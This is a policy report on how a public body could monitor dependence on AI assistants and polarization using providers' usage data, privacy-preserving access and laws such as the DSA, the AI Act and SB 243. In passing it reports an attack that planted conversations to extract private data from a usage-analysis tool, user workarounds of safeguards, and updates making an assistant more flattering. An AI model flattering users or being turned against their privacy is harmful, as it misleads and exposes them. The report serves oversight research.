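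A monitoring body would need providers' records to estimate how common attachment to AI assistants is in the whole population, because those records include people who would never volunteer for a study. Providers also have exact counts of users by age and country, and records of use on phones and by voice. Outside sources lack these figures, which would serve as the denominators for calculating rates.

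Researchers depend on providers even more when they study causes. Feature trials require providers' cooperation, and so does studying the effects of an update. Repeated tests of model outputs can show that an assistant became more flattering in March, but only the provider knows which users received the new version and when.

Donated histories would remain useful even if providers shared all of this. A monitoring body could ask a provider to run its dependence classifier on the histories of donors who had also answered a survey, then compare the results with the donors' answers about their lives. That would give an outside estimate of the classifier's error rates.

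## Terms on which companies could share usage data

Companies already publish some figures on how people use their assistants, but few of those a monitoring body most needs. The non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports from or about 13 organisations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*. It found that the public knows more than ever about AI use and its possible effects on jobs, but does not know how common harms, serious incidents or wider social effects are. Smith (2026), *Report on foundation model impacts released*, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta among the organisations covered, but not Character.AI or the maker of Replika, so the review omits some of the products best known for companionship.

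Partnership on AI notes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. A monitoring body could work with privately disclosed data, but outsiders would find its conclusions hard to check.

### Four levels of access

The simplest arrangement is for every provider to publish the same basic statistics. Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* recommends sharing figures on activity and on use by place, sector and purpose. If providers also published counts by age and hours of use, a monitoring body would have most of the denominators it needs to calculate rates. These figures reveal little about any individual, but the monitoring body could use them only for questions that someone chose in advance.

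A provider can also analyze its own records to answer outside researchers' questions and return only totals. Researchers could then ask new questions, such as how often people tell an assistant that they should be asleep. They would have to trust the provider to run the analysis correctly, and they could not read the conversations behind a surprising result.

In a secure research room, or data clean room, approved outside researchers analyse detailed records on monitored computers and take away only results that staff have checked. The researchers could follow the same accounts for a year or compare a classifier's labels with the conversations it labelled. The US Treasury runs a similar environment for financial data, but people tell chatbots personal things that financial records don't contain. In *Grounding AI Policy*, Nicholas (2024) doubts that this or any other existing method protects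 privacy well enough for chat logs.

Consented linkage connects a person's usage records to their survey answers or medical records, with their permission. It shows exposure and outcome for the same person, which the other levels normally cannot, but it needs large surveys. If half of 10,000 respondents use assistants and 40% of those agree to linkage, the body would have linked records for 2,000 people. If 1% of them were dependent, that would be only about 20 people.

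| Level | What it reveals | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common statistics | How many people use assistants, how much and for what | Agreeing on definitions | Providers count differently or leave people out |
| Outside questions run by the provider | How often a given behaviour appears in conversations | Staff time to review each question and result | Badly worded questions produce misleading totals |
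| Secure research room | Changes in the same accounts over time, and classifier errors | Building and supervising the room | A leak exposes intimate records |
| Consented linkage | Whether heavier or different use goes with worse outcomes | Recruiting people and matching records | Unrepresentative volunteers, and very sensitive combined files |

A body could collect common statistics every quarter and save the more intrusive levels for signals that it needs to investigate.

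### Counting each heavy user once

Even if providers all report the same statistics, people who use several assistants may be counted more than once. Suppose five providers each report 2 million heavy users, meaning people who spend more than an hour a day with that provider's assistant. The total could be anywhere from 2 million people, if the same people appear in all five counts, to 10 million, if nobody appears in more than one. If 20,000 of these people seek treatment for dependence in a year, the rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1%.

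A population survey could narrow the range. If heavy users in the survey pass the one-hour mark on an average of 1.25 assistants, the total is 10 million ÷ 1.25 = 8 million. Providers could instead match scrambled email addresses through a neutral party that reports only the size of the overlap. This would miss people who use different addresses for different services.

Neither method would find the hypothetical user who splits three hours a day evenly among four assistants, because that person appears in none of the five counts. The body would need linked records or browser panels to include such people.

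### Anthropic's 2026 pilot

In 2026, three outside groups studied how people use Claude through Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders of an AI company's own usage data.

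The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. Software then grouped similar answers and dropped any group with too few conversations or accounts. The researchers received descriptions of the remaining groups and the number of conversations in each, but no raw text.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes agreements under which the company could review the groups' work only for user privacy, information that might help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups could publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. They had about 60 days to analyse the results and share first drafts. The corrections Anthropic requested concerned descriptions of its tool. However, the company chose groups it already knew, paid for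 the analysis and had the final decision on which data to release.

The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In the Oxford group's early results, people tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, though this does not show which caused the other. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. None of these studies was designed to measure dependence or polarization.

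Writing good questions was difficult because nobody could read the conversations to check the answers. Anthropic's staff revise their questions over several weeks, but repeated privacy reviews would have made this impractical for outsiders. The groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare answers with the text. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on the Claude data. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it strongly suspected the wording was at fault.

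The company also altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. Excluding the question it dropped, these changes affected 1.8% to 3.3% of each study's categories, covering 3.0% to 4.3% of conversations. These shares are small, but a harm that a monitoring body is looking for could be even rarer.

Anthropic warns against using the open-ended categories to make strong claims about how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed answer options instead. Claude tends to find a problem when asked to look for one, and two runs on the same data produce different categories. A body that compared these categories every quarter could mistake such differences for a trend. Anthropic's published accuracy checks covered conversation topics, not users' emotions, so a classifier for dependence would need its own validation.

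The minimum group size is another obstacle to studying rare harms. At the rate that Sharma and colleagues found for severe risk of distorted beliefs (0.076%), a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 190 with that risk. Dividing them by age, language and purpose could leave every group below the minimum. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially to protect privacy, which would hide more of these groups.

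The pilot was slow by the standards of an AI lab and took a lot of staff time. The partnerships began in February, and only the Stanford group had finished its report when Anthropic published its account in August. Anthropic has not yet determined whether it can expand the programme.

### How well the privacy protections worked

Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results before it released them. The researchers could not identify anyone, though they linked one category to a popular open-source software project.

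The audit did not settle whether the tool protects users' privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of the tool, not Anthropic's live system, on invented medical conversations mixed with real public ones. By adding conversations of their own, the researchers got the tool to reveal the medical history in up to 65% of the targeted conversations.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because outsiders don't know in advance which dates or questions a study will cover. Planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could have that information, and that the audit did not consider this.

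A monitoring body would be more exposed than the pilot was, because it would publish its questions and repeat them on a regular schedule. It could reduce this risk by choosing sampling dates at random and keeping them secret until afterwards.

### Differential privacy

The protections in Anthropic's tool depend partly on how well language models remove personal details. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead, usually by adding random noise to results. It limits how much any result can depend on one person's data:

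Probability of a result with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much including one person's data can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. The term δ (delta) allows a very small chance that the limit fails, and is zero in the examples below. With an ε of 0.5, including someone's data can make any result at most e^0.5 (about 1.65) times as likely.

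If several analyses of the same people are each differentially private, the combination is too, a property called composition (Steinke 2022, *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*). But the privacy budgets (ε) add up. If a person uses five assistants and each provider publishes a release with a budget of 0.5, the combined budget is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the limit (e^ε) rises from 1.65 to about 12.2. The five releases together would exceed the traditional rule of thumb that ε should be no more than 1, given in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues), even though each release meets it.

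If the providers repeat these releases every quarter, the combined budget reaches 10 after a year. No single provider would notice, because each sees only its own releases. The monitoring body would therefore have to set one budget per person and divide it among providers and quarters.

Smaller budgets make the figures less precise. If the five providers split a combined budget of 1 equally for one quarter, each would get 0.2. A standard method would then add noise to a single count with a standard deviation of about 7 people, which is negligible in a count of 2 million. But if a provider published 100 overlapping breakdowns, each would get only 0.002, and the standard deviation would be about 700 people. In a group of 1,000 dependent teenagers, that would hide even a 50% rise. Near and colleagues warn that noise affects small groups most.

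*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to summaries of chatbot conversations. The system groups similar conversations, adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that then appear too small. It counts keywords from a fixed list and adds noise to those counts. A language model then writes a summary using only the most frequent keywords, so the guarantee holds even if the model doesn't follow its privacy instructions.

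However, it protects each conversation separately, so a budget of 0.5 per conversation could add up to 10 for someone with 20 conversations in the data. Heavy users, the people a monitoring body most wants to study, would have the least protection unless the agreement applies the budget to everything one person contributes.

### OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange

In June, OpenAI started a programme that gives researchers access to approved product and usage data if they sign a non-disclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI rules out sharing conversation data "under any circumstances". Each project is offered a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for a research assistant or contractor, which comes to $70,000 for a six-month project. OpenAI lists 14 researchers or teams in the first group, from institutions including Columbia, Yale and HEC Paris.

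The researchers or their assistants must do the analysis themselves, which could give them more control than the groups in Anthropic's pilot had. Those groups submitted questions and received finished categories. Anthropic's tool, however, draws on the content of conversations.

Anthropic's terms on publication are clearer than OpenAI's. OpenAI promises researchers independence in study design and analysis, but requires them to coordinate publication with the company to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". A company could use the requirement for appropriate context to dispute any unflattering sentence. OpenAI describes its terms as preliminary, so the final contracts may be more specific.

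The exchange also covers only economic questions, such as the effects of AI on jobs, schools and small businesses. A project on household welfare might examine how people spend their time, but the list of topics doesn't include dependence or polarization.

### Meta's research partnerships

Social media companies have tried data sharing for longer. In 2018, Facebook agreed to give academics data through Social Science One, an organisation set up for the purpose. King and Persily report in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they expected the work to take two months, but it took twenty. Much of that time went on negotiating over privacy law and building systems to share data safely. The resulting dataset covered 38 million web links shared on Facebook, with noise added for differential privacy. Facebook let Social Science One approve the researchers,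 as it had promised, and had no right to approve their findings.

This independence did not ensure that the data were correct. In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the data left out users with no detectable political leaning, who made up roughly half of its American users. According to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*, the Italian researcher Fabio Giglietto noticed the error when he compared the data with a report Facebook had published.

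The data were also biased because they covered only links with at least 100 public shares, a threshold that fake news was more likely to pass. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) estimated that fake news made up 7% of clicks in the corrected data for December 2018, compared with 2.5% in a representative panel. Minimum group sizes could similarly distort figures on AI assistants if some harms are spread more thinly across groups than others.

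A second partnership studied the 2020 American election. Facebook (2020) announced that two outside academics would lead the external side and had chosen 15 more. It promised independence, transparency and consent. Facebook paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. When the first papers appeared, Meta stated in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

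Michael Wagner, the independent observer of Meta's 2020 US election research partnership, spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but described it as "independence by permission". In an interview (Hendrix, 2023, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*), he explained that the academics controlled the study design and the interpretation of results but had no access to individual users' raw data. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics test new designs for the feed.

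The academics also depended on Meta to tell them what was possible. One team asked for network data showing who follows whom, and Meta declined. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

Meta also influenced the order of the work. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and they had told Wagner that they expected those to show the smallest effects. The recommendation could have an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. The first four papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for polarization. The rest took much longer. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists six papers, the last from December 2024, four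 years after the election.

The most serious problem, which came to light later, was that the published paper on one experiment did not report 63 emergency changes Meta made to Facebook's usual feed during the experiment, partly to reduce election misinformation. The experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the usual feed than in one that showed posts in order of time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out the changes in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Using the Social Science One data, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the changes.

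The emergency changes may therefore explain a considerable part of the 40.9% difference. The two figures can't be subtracted from each other because they use different definitions of untrustworthy content and their dates do not match exactly. But readers could easily have concluded that Facebook's normal feed reduces misinformation, when the experiment had partly measured a temporary feed. A trial of an AI assistant would have the same problem if the provider changed the model halfway through without telling the researchers.

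### What an agreement should contain

Each of these programmes lacked something a monitoring body would need. The terms below are a proposal based on their difficulties, and the time periods are only examples.

| Term | What the parties would agree |
|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Every provider counts users, hours and heavy use in the same way, and tests its classifiers on the same examples |
| Fixed schedule | Providers deliver the same figures every quarter, whatever they show, and publish corrections beside the old figures |
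| Notice of product changes | Providers report changes to models, instructions, memory and filters when they happen, with the share of users affected |
| Retention | Providers keep the records needed to recheck their figures for two years, and the body deletes linked personal records by a set date |
| Audit | An outside auditor recalculates a sample of figures and checks for missing users, and a privacy specialist tests each type of release |
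| Freedom to publish | Providers have 30 days to point out errors or personal data, but cannot block or delay publication after that |
| Trade secrets | The agreement lists what counts as secret, and someone independent of the provider settles disputes |
| Competition law | Providers send figures to the body and not to each other, and the body publishes combined figures after a delay |
| Personal data | The agreement states the legal basis for each use, requires separate consent for linkage, and sets one privacy budget per person |

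Some of these terms conflict. An auditor can check a classifier more thoroughly if the provider keeps old conversations, but users who delete a conversation expect it to disappear. The provider could keep daily totals for all users and conversation text only from those who have agreed to this.

Competition law also affects what the body can publish. If only two providers offer companion products in a country, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. The body could combine several countries or publish rates instead of counts. It could still give each provider its own results privately.

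### Providers' objections

Privacy is the most obvious objection to sharing usage data. People ask chatbots about illness, sex and their employers' secrets, and may stop asking if they think researchers are reading. This is a strong argument against handing over transcripts, but not against publishing the number of users by age. Providers already analyse conversations for their own purposes, so publishing another total from the same analysis adds little risk if the monitoring body tracks the combined privacy budget across all releases.

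Companies also fear legal penalties. Facebook argued that European privacy law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) prevented researchers from analysing data on individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that Facebook, unlike them, had paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. They asked regulators to define clearly what companies may share for research.

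Companies can also use privacy law as an excuse. Nicholas describes how Facebook cited its FTC settlement when it shut down a New York University project in which volunteers shared the political adverts they saw. The FTC replied that the settlement did not forbid the project, and criticised the company for using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

Trade secrets are a stronger reason to protect the text of conversations than to withhold usage statistics. Researchers at Berkeley trained a model for about $300 on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They estimated, using GPT-4 as the judge, that the model reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. A competitor could train a model this way on leaked transcripts, but not on a table of hours of use by age group. Such a table could still help a rival decide where to advertise, which is a reason to delay publication by a few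 months.

A provider may also worry that honest reporting will make its product look worse than its rivals'. If one company searches carefully for signs of dependence and another hardly looks, the careful company will report more cases. Shared definitions and test sets would reduce this problem, and the body could publish each classifier's error rates beside its results. Outside scrutiny can also help a company's reputation. Facebook data that left out some users had made fake news look more common than it was, and correcting the data lowered the measured share of clicks going to fake news from 10% to 7%.

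The last objection is cost, and Anthropic's experience supports it. But much of the work in the pilot went into reviewing new questions and open-ended descriptions, so a fixed set of counts should be much cheaper to repeat once providers have built it. Small companies could supply only basic numbers, and a shared fund could pay for secure research rooms.

Even a provider that accepts all these terms can later withdraw. When Bagchi and colleagues wrote in 2024, Facebook had not updated the data it shared on web links since 2022. A provider whose figures are getting worse has the strongest reason to stop reporting. Unless a law requires companies to continue, an agreement is therefore most likely to fail when the monitoring body most needs the data.

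## Laws that can require companies to provide data

A provider can leave a voluntary data-sharing agreement when its figures get worse, but if the law requires it to share data, a regulator can fine it for refusing. Whether a law could support monitoring across providers depends on which assistants it covers, what data companies must provide, who receives the data, and whether the recipients may combine it with other companies' data. The European Union has gone furthest in requiring companies to provide data, although it wrote its main law with social networks and conventional search engines in mind.

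### ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets the EU's rules for online services. The European Commission can designate a service as very large once it reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The DSA's strictest rules apply to these designated services. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that had previously contained only Google Search and Bing.

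The law reaches few other assistants. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) records no additions to the list between August and mid-October, which leaves ChatGPT as the only stand-alone assistant on it, without Claude, Character.AI or Replika. A business that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models does not inherit ChatGPT's status, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation*. AI features inside a designated service are easier to reach. In January, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the assistant built into X.

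ChatGPT and the other designated services must comply with the strictest rules within four months of notification, "i.e. by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

### The dispute over ordinary chat

OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, counting only people who use ChatGPT's search function. The designation names the service simply as "ChatGPT", and lawyers and politicians disagree about whether the strictest duties apply only to search or also to ordinary conversation, where dependence is far more likely to develop.

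The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* describes a narrow reading of the DSA. Under this reading, the law should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply if the user then discusses with it whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, said that risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency and addictive design, fall outside the strongest obligations. She asked the Commission to clarify which rules cover them.

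The wider reading rests on the text of the law, which requires a designated company to assess risks from the design and functioning of its service and "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as such a system. They also cite a precedent for the narrow reading, the Commission's designation of Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, go further and argue that ChatGPT serves the same purpose as a search engine even when it answers from its training data. They cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, in which case a narrow reading would leave out more than half of them.

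In a press release reposted as *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and claims powers to investigate its functionalities and, where applicable, any related system. In July, the Commission issued preliminary findings about addictive design on Instagram and Facebook, so it already treats design choices as a source of risk.

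The wider reading seems more workable, because ChatGPT may search the web for one reply and not for the next. Suppose it searches for 5 of the 60 replies in a conversation. Under the narrow reading, OpenAI would have to assess how those 5 affect the user's mental health but could ignore the other 55. The question is open, however. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) noted in February that no court had yet interpreted the DSA's definition of a search engine for generative AI.

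### Risk assessments and audits

OpenAI will have to assess the systemic risks of its service every year, reduce the ones it finds, and pay for an independent audit. The DSA's list of risks includes serious harm to mental well-being and negative effects on elections and civic debate, so dependence and polarization plausibly fit. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that OpenAI must also assess these risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. That could give regulators advance notice of some product changes, though probably not of a small update that makes ChatGPT more flattering.

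The Commission and Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, can demand data to check that OpenAI complies. The public gets much less, because companies publish their assessments only after the audit and may remove confidential information first. The Commission designated the first services in April 2023, and they published their reports in November 2024. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's first report would appear in about March 2028.

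These reports are also hard to compare. Each company chooses its own measures, so a monitor could not simply add up the results. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the reports as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and Scott and Jahangir's outlet built an AI search tool to help people read them.

### Requests by vetted researchers

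Article 40 of the DSA is more useful to a monitor because it lets outsiders choose the research question. A vetted researcher can request non-public data from a designated service to study systemic risks in the EU or test whether the company's remedies work. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

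Suppose a university team wants to know whether people who use ChatGPT late at night go on to use it more. The team applies through an online portal. OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would decide, as its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* confirms. The regulator has 80 working days (about 16 weeks) to send OpenAI a formal request or explain its refusal, and it can take longer if it gives reasons. OpenAI can then ask for changes to the request, and the two sides may try mediation.

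OpenAI should publish a catalogue of its data, but researchers may also ask for data that the catalogue leaves out. The company cannot automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds, though the regulator may impose stricter security, such as requiring the researchers to work in a secure environment that data cannot leave.

The rules allow researchers to combine the data with other sources, but in practice this depends on where the data are kept. If OpenAI and Google each keep their records in their own secure environment, researchers cannot match users across the two. The rules permit the regulator to avoid this by choosing an environment that a third party runs. Researchers would still need a lawful basis for matching people, since conversations reveal illnesses and political opinions, which EU privacy law specially protects.

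The system has started slowly. The European Commission counted 49 applications by 19 May, nearly seven months after the process opened (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official, no researcher had obtained access by then. In Germany, researchers had withdrawn six of the eight applications filed by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). By September, however, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries divert readers from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

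A second route, open to non-profits as well as universities, covers data that anyone can see on a designated service. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing such access. This route suits social networks better than assistants, because most conversations with ChatGPT are private.

Article 40 would be a poor basis for routine monitoring even if it worked smoothly. Researchers must show that the data and the period they request are necessary for a specific project, while a monitoring body needs the same figures every quarter for years. Article 40 would work better for investigating a particular signal.

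### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates the models behind assistants as well as some uses of AI. It covers companies that the DSA does not, because its strictest rules for general-purpose models depend mainly on a model's capabilities. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, regardless of how many people use it.

Developers of such models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to someone's health and breaches of fundamental rights. Under the code of practice that many large developers have signed, a company should send a first report within 10 days if its model may have contributed to a death and within 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health. A suicide after months of conversation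 with a chatbot could qualify as a serious incident, but a slight loss of sleep among a million people or a slow change in a country's political opinions would not.

Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents from model developers, test their models, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could use these powers to compare how several companies' models respond to lonely users. But the AI Office must protect confidential information, so an outside monitor probably would not receive the documents.

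The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include effects on public health and society, but the accompanying guidance concentrates on biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now called the guidance "more focused on so-called existential risks than risks to fundamental rights". Large-scale manipulation might include a deliberate campaign to polarize voters, but dependence on AI assistants doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

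### Crisis referrals in California

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, deals directly with companionship. It covers chatbots from companies of any size that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots that only provide customer service or help with work, as well as some video-game characters and voice assistants. A general-purpose assistant that remembers its users and chats about their lives probably falls within the definition, though a provider might contest this.

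From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports. Because every operator counts the same event, anyone can add up the figures across operators.

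The total will be difficult to interpret. In this invented example, a provider improves its detection while the underlying problem becomes less common.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Share that the provider detects | 50% | 80% |
| Referrals | 5,000 | 7,200 |
| Referrals per 100,000 users | 50 | 60 |
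| Actual conversations per 100,000 users | 100 | 75 |

The published count rises by 44%, although such conversations have fallen by 10%. Dividing by the number of users only partly corrects this, because the referral rate still rises by 20% while the actual rate falls by 25%. To recover the actual rate, an analyst must also divide by the share of conversations detected (60 ÷ 0.8 = 75). This assumes that every referral is correct and that each detected conversation produces one referral.

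SB 243 limits companies' reports to the items it lists, which do not include user numbers or detection rates, so the state cannot use the reports to ask for either figure. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but companies can comply using different methods, so their counts may not be comparable.

### Information orders from the Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order companies to answer questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots, how they test for and monitor harm, especially to children, and how they enforce age limits. The orders covered several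 of the largest providers, but not Anthropic or the maker of Replika.

FTC staff can combine the answers and publish the findings, provided they do not reveal trade secrets or confidential commercial information. The work can take years, and an assistant would change many times in that period. The agency sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

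Section 6(b) also allows the FTC to require annual reports. In the 1970s, it used this power to collect yearly figures in a standard form from hundreds of large manufacturers. A similar programme for AI assistants could collect the number of users and hours of use by age group. The FTC would normally need clearance from the White House budget office to put identical questions to ten or more companies. It can also subpoena a company it suspects of deceiving or harming consumers, but investigators choose such evidence to build a case, so it is unlikely to form a consistent series.

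### Powers in Britain and China

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations that require online services to give information to independent safety researchers, but the power has no effect until ministers use it. An expert taskforce concluded in September that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) notes that X ended free access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed a widely used research tool in 2024. The new power applies to services under the Online Safety Act. As passed in 2023, that law covered chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other, but not companion apps that do neither.

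In Britain, the Office for National Statistics may have a more useful power, since it can require larger businesses to supply data that it needs for official statistics. It could, in principle, ask every major provider for the same usage figures and compare them with its own surveys of health and well-being. It already has secure facilities where approved researchers analyse sensitive data. However, it would have to show that it needed the figures, and it might struggle to enforce a demand for data against a company that keeps its records in California.

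China has considered asking for usage figures directly. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that required a safety assessment once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment had to cover the number of users, how long they used the service, their ages, and how the provider identified people at high risk. Under the draft, providers also had to assess users' emotions and dependence. These are close to the figures a monitor would want, but they would go to provincial authorities, and monitoring people's emotions so closely is dangerous in a country that censors political speech.

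### What no current law supplies

| Power | Assistants covered | Data | Recipient | Can anyone combine them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA risk assessments and audits | ChatGPT, perhaps only its search function, and AI features in other designated services | Each company's own account of its risks | Regulators, then the public | Poorly, because measures differ |
| DSA vetted access | The same | Non-public data for an approved project | Researchers | Yes, if secure environments allow it |
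| AI Act | The most capable models, whatever product they run in | Serious incidents, documents and test results | Mainly the AI Office | Within the AI Office |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots in California | Referral counts and procedures | A state office, then the public | Yes, but without rates |
| FTC orders | Companies the FTC selects | Answers to its questions | FTC staff | Yes, within the agency |
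| UK statistics power | Larger businesses | Data needed for official statistics | The statistics office | Yes |

None of these powers currently produces a common measure of exposure. The DSA's user counts come closest, because every search engine and platform must publish them at least every six months. But PPC Land notes that the Commission does not endorse the companies' methods. Google Search declared 364 million monthly users and Bing 119 million. Adding ChatGPT brings the total to 642 million, in a union of about 450 million people. Many people clearly use more than one of these services, but the figures do not show how many. They also don't measure time spent, so someone who looks up one recipe a month counts the same as someone who talks to ChatGPT for three hours every night.

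Laws that select companies by size also tend to miss effects that build up across many small ones. For example, thirty companion apps with 2 million EU users each could have up to 60 million users between them, but none would come near the DSA's threshold of 45 million.

The data companies provide under these laws also rarely shows how using AI assistants affects people. The laws can require OpenAI to count late-night conversations, but OpenAI does not know which users later lost a job or stopped seeing friends. Only the British statistics office could readily compare providers' figures with surveys of the whole population, and it would still need people's consent or another lawful basis to link individual records.

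A law could provide some of the missing data by requiring every provider above a low threshold, such as 100,000 users, to report the same measures of users and hours each quarter. The monitoring body would still need a survey to correct for people who use several assistants.

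## Choosing the body, its powers and its response to a warning

Even if a law makes every provider report the same figures, an organisation still has to receive them, decide what they mean and get someone to act. Seven kinds of organisation could do some or all of this work. The ratings below are judgements about a typical rich democracy, and some would be lower where ministers put pressure on statisticians.

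| Host | Access to data | Independence | Privacy protection | Skill | Speed | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Strong, can demand data | Medium, both ministers and industry lobby it | Medium, may reuse data in enforcement | Strong on law, weaker on surveys | Slow | Strong |
| Statistics office | Strong where it can compel companies | Strong | Strong | Strong on surveys, weak on AI | Slow but regular | None |
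| Public-health agency | Strong on illness, weak on AI use | Medium | Strong | Strong on dependence, weak on polarization | Fast in emergencies | Medium, can advise clinicians and the public |
| AI security institute | Medium, through agreements with developers | Medium, needs developers' goodwill | Little experience with personal records | Strong on models, weaker on population surveys | Fast | Weak |
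| Industry forum | Strong if members agree | Weak | Medium | Strong on products | Fast | Medium, members can change products but need not |
| University or non-profit consortium | Weak without a law or companies' consent | Strong if its funding is independent | Medium | Strong on people | Slow | Weak, relies on publicity |
| International network | Limited to what members send | Medium | Strong if it takes only totals | Strong when members pool staff | Slow | Weak |

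No host does well on all six tests. The regulator and the statistics office come closest to making up for each other's weaknesses, since the regulator can change products and the statistics office can hold sensitive data without having a stake in the result.

AI security institutes, the government teams that test advanced models, would be useful partners. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, recommends them as intermediaries with developers because they have technical credibility, government backing and existing relationships with the companies. The institutes could also help design the monthly test conversations.

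A public-health agency is an obvious candidate for monitoring dependence. In March, the World Health Organization published an expert workshop's recommendations to treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern and to track outcomes such as emotional dependence. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), the experts wanted the recommendations to cover all generative AI, including products with no mental-health purpose. But a health agency is badly placed to study polarization, because voters would have good reason to object if it treated their opinions as a health problem.

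### Government leadership

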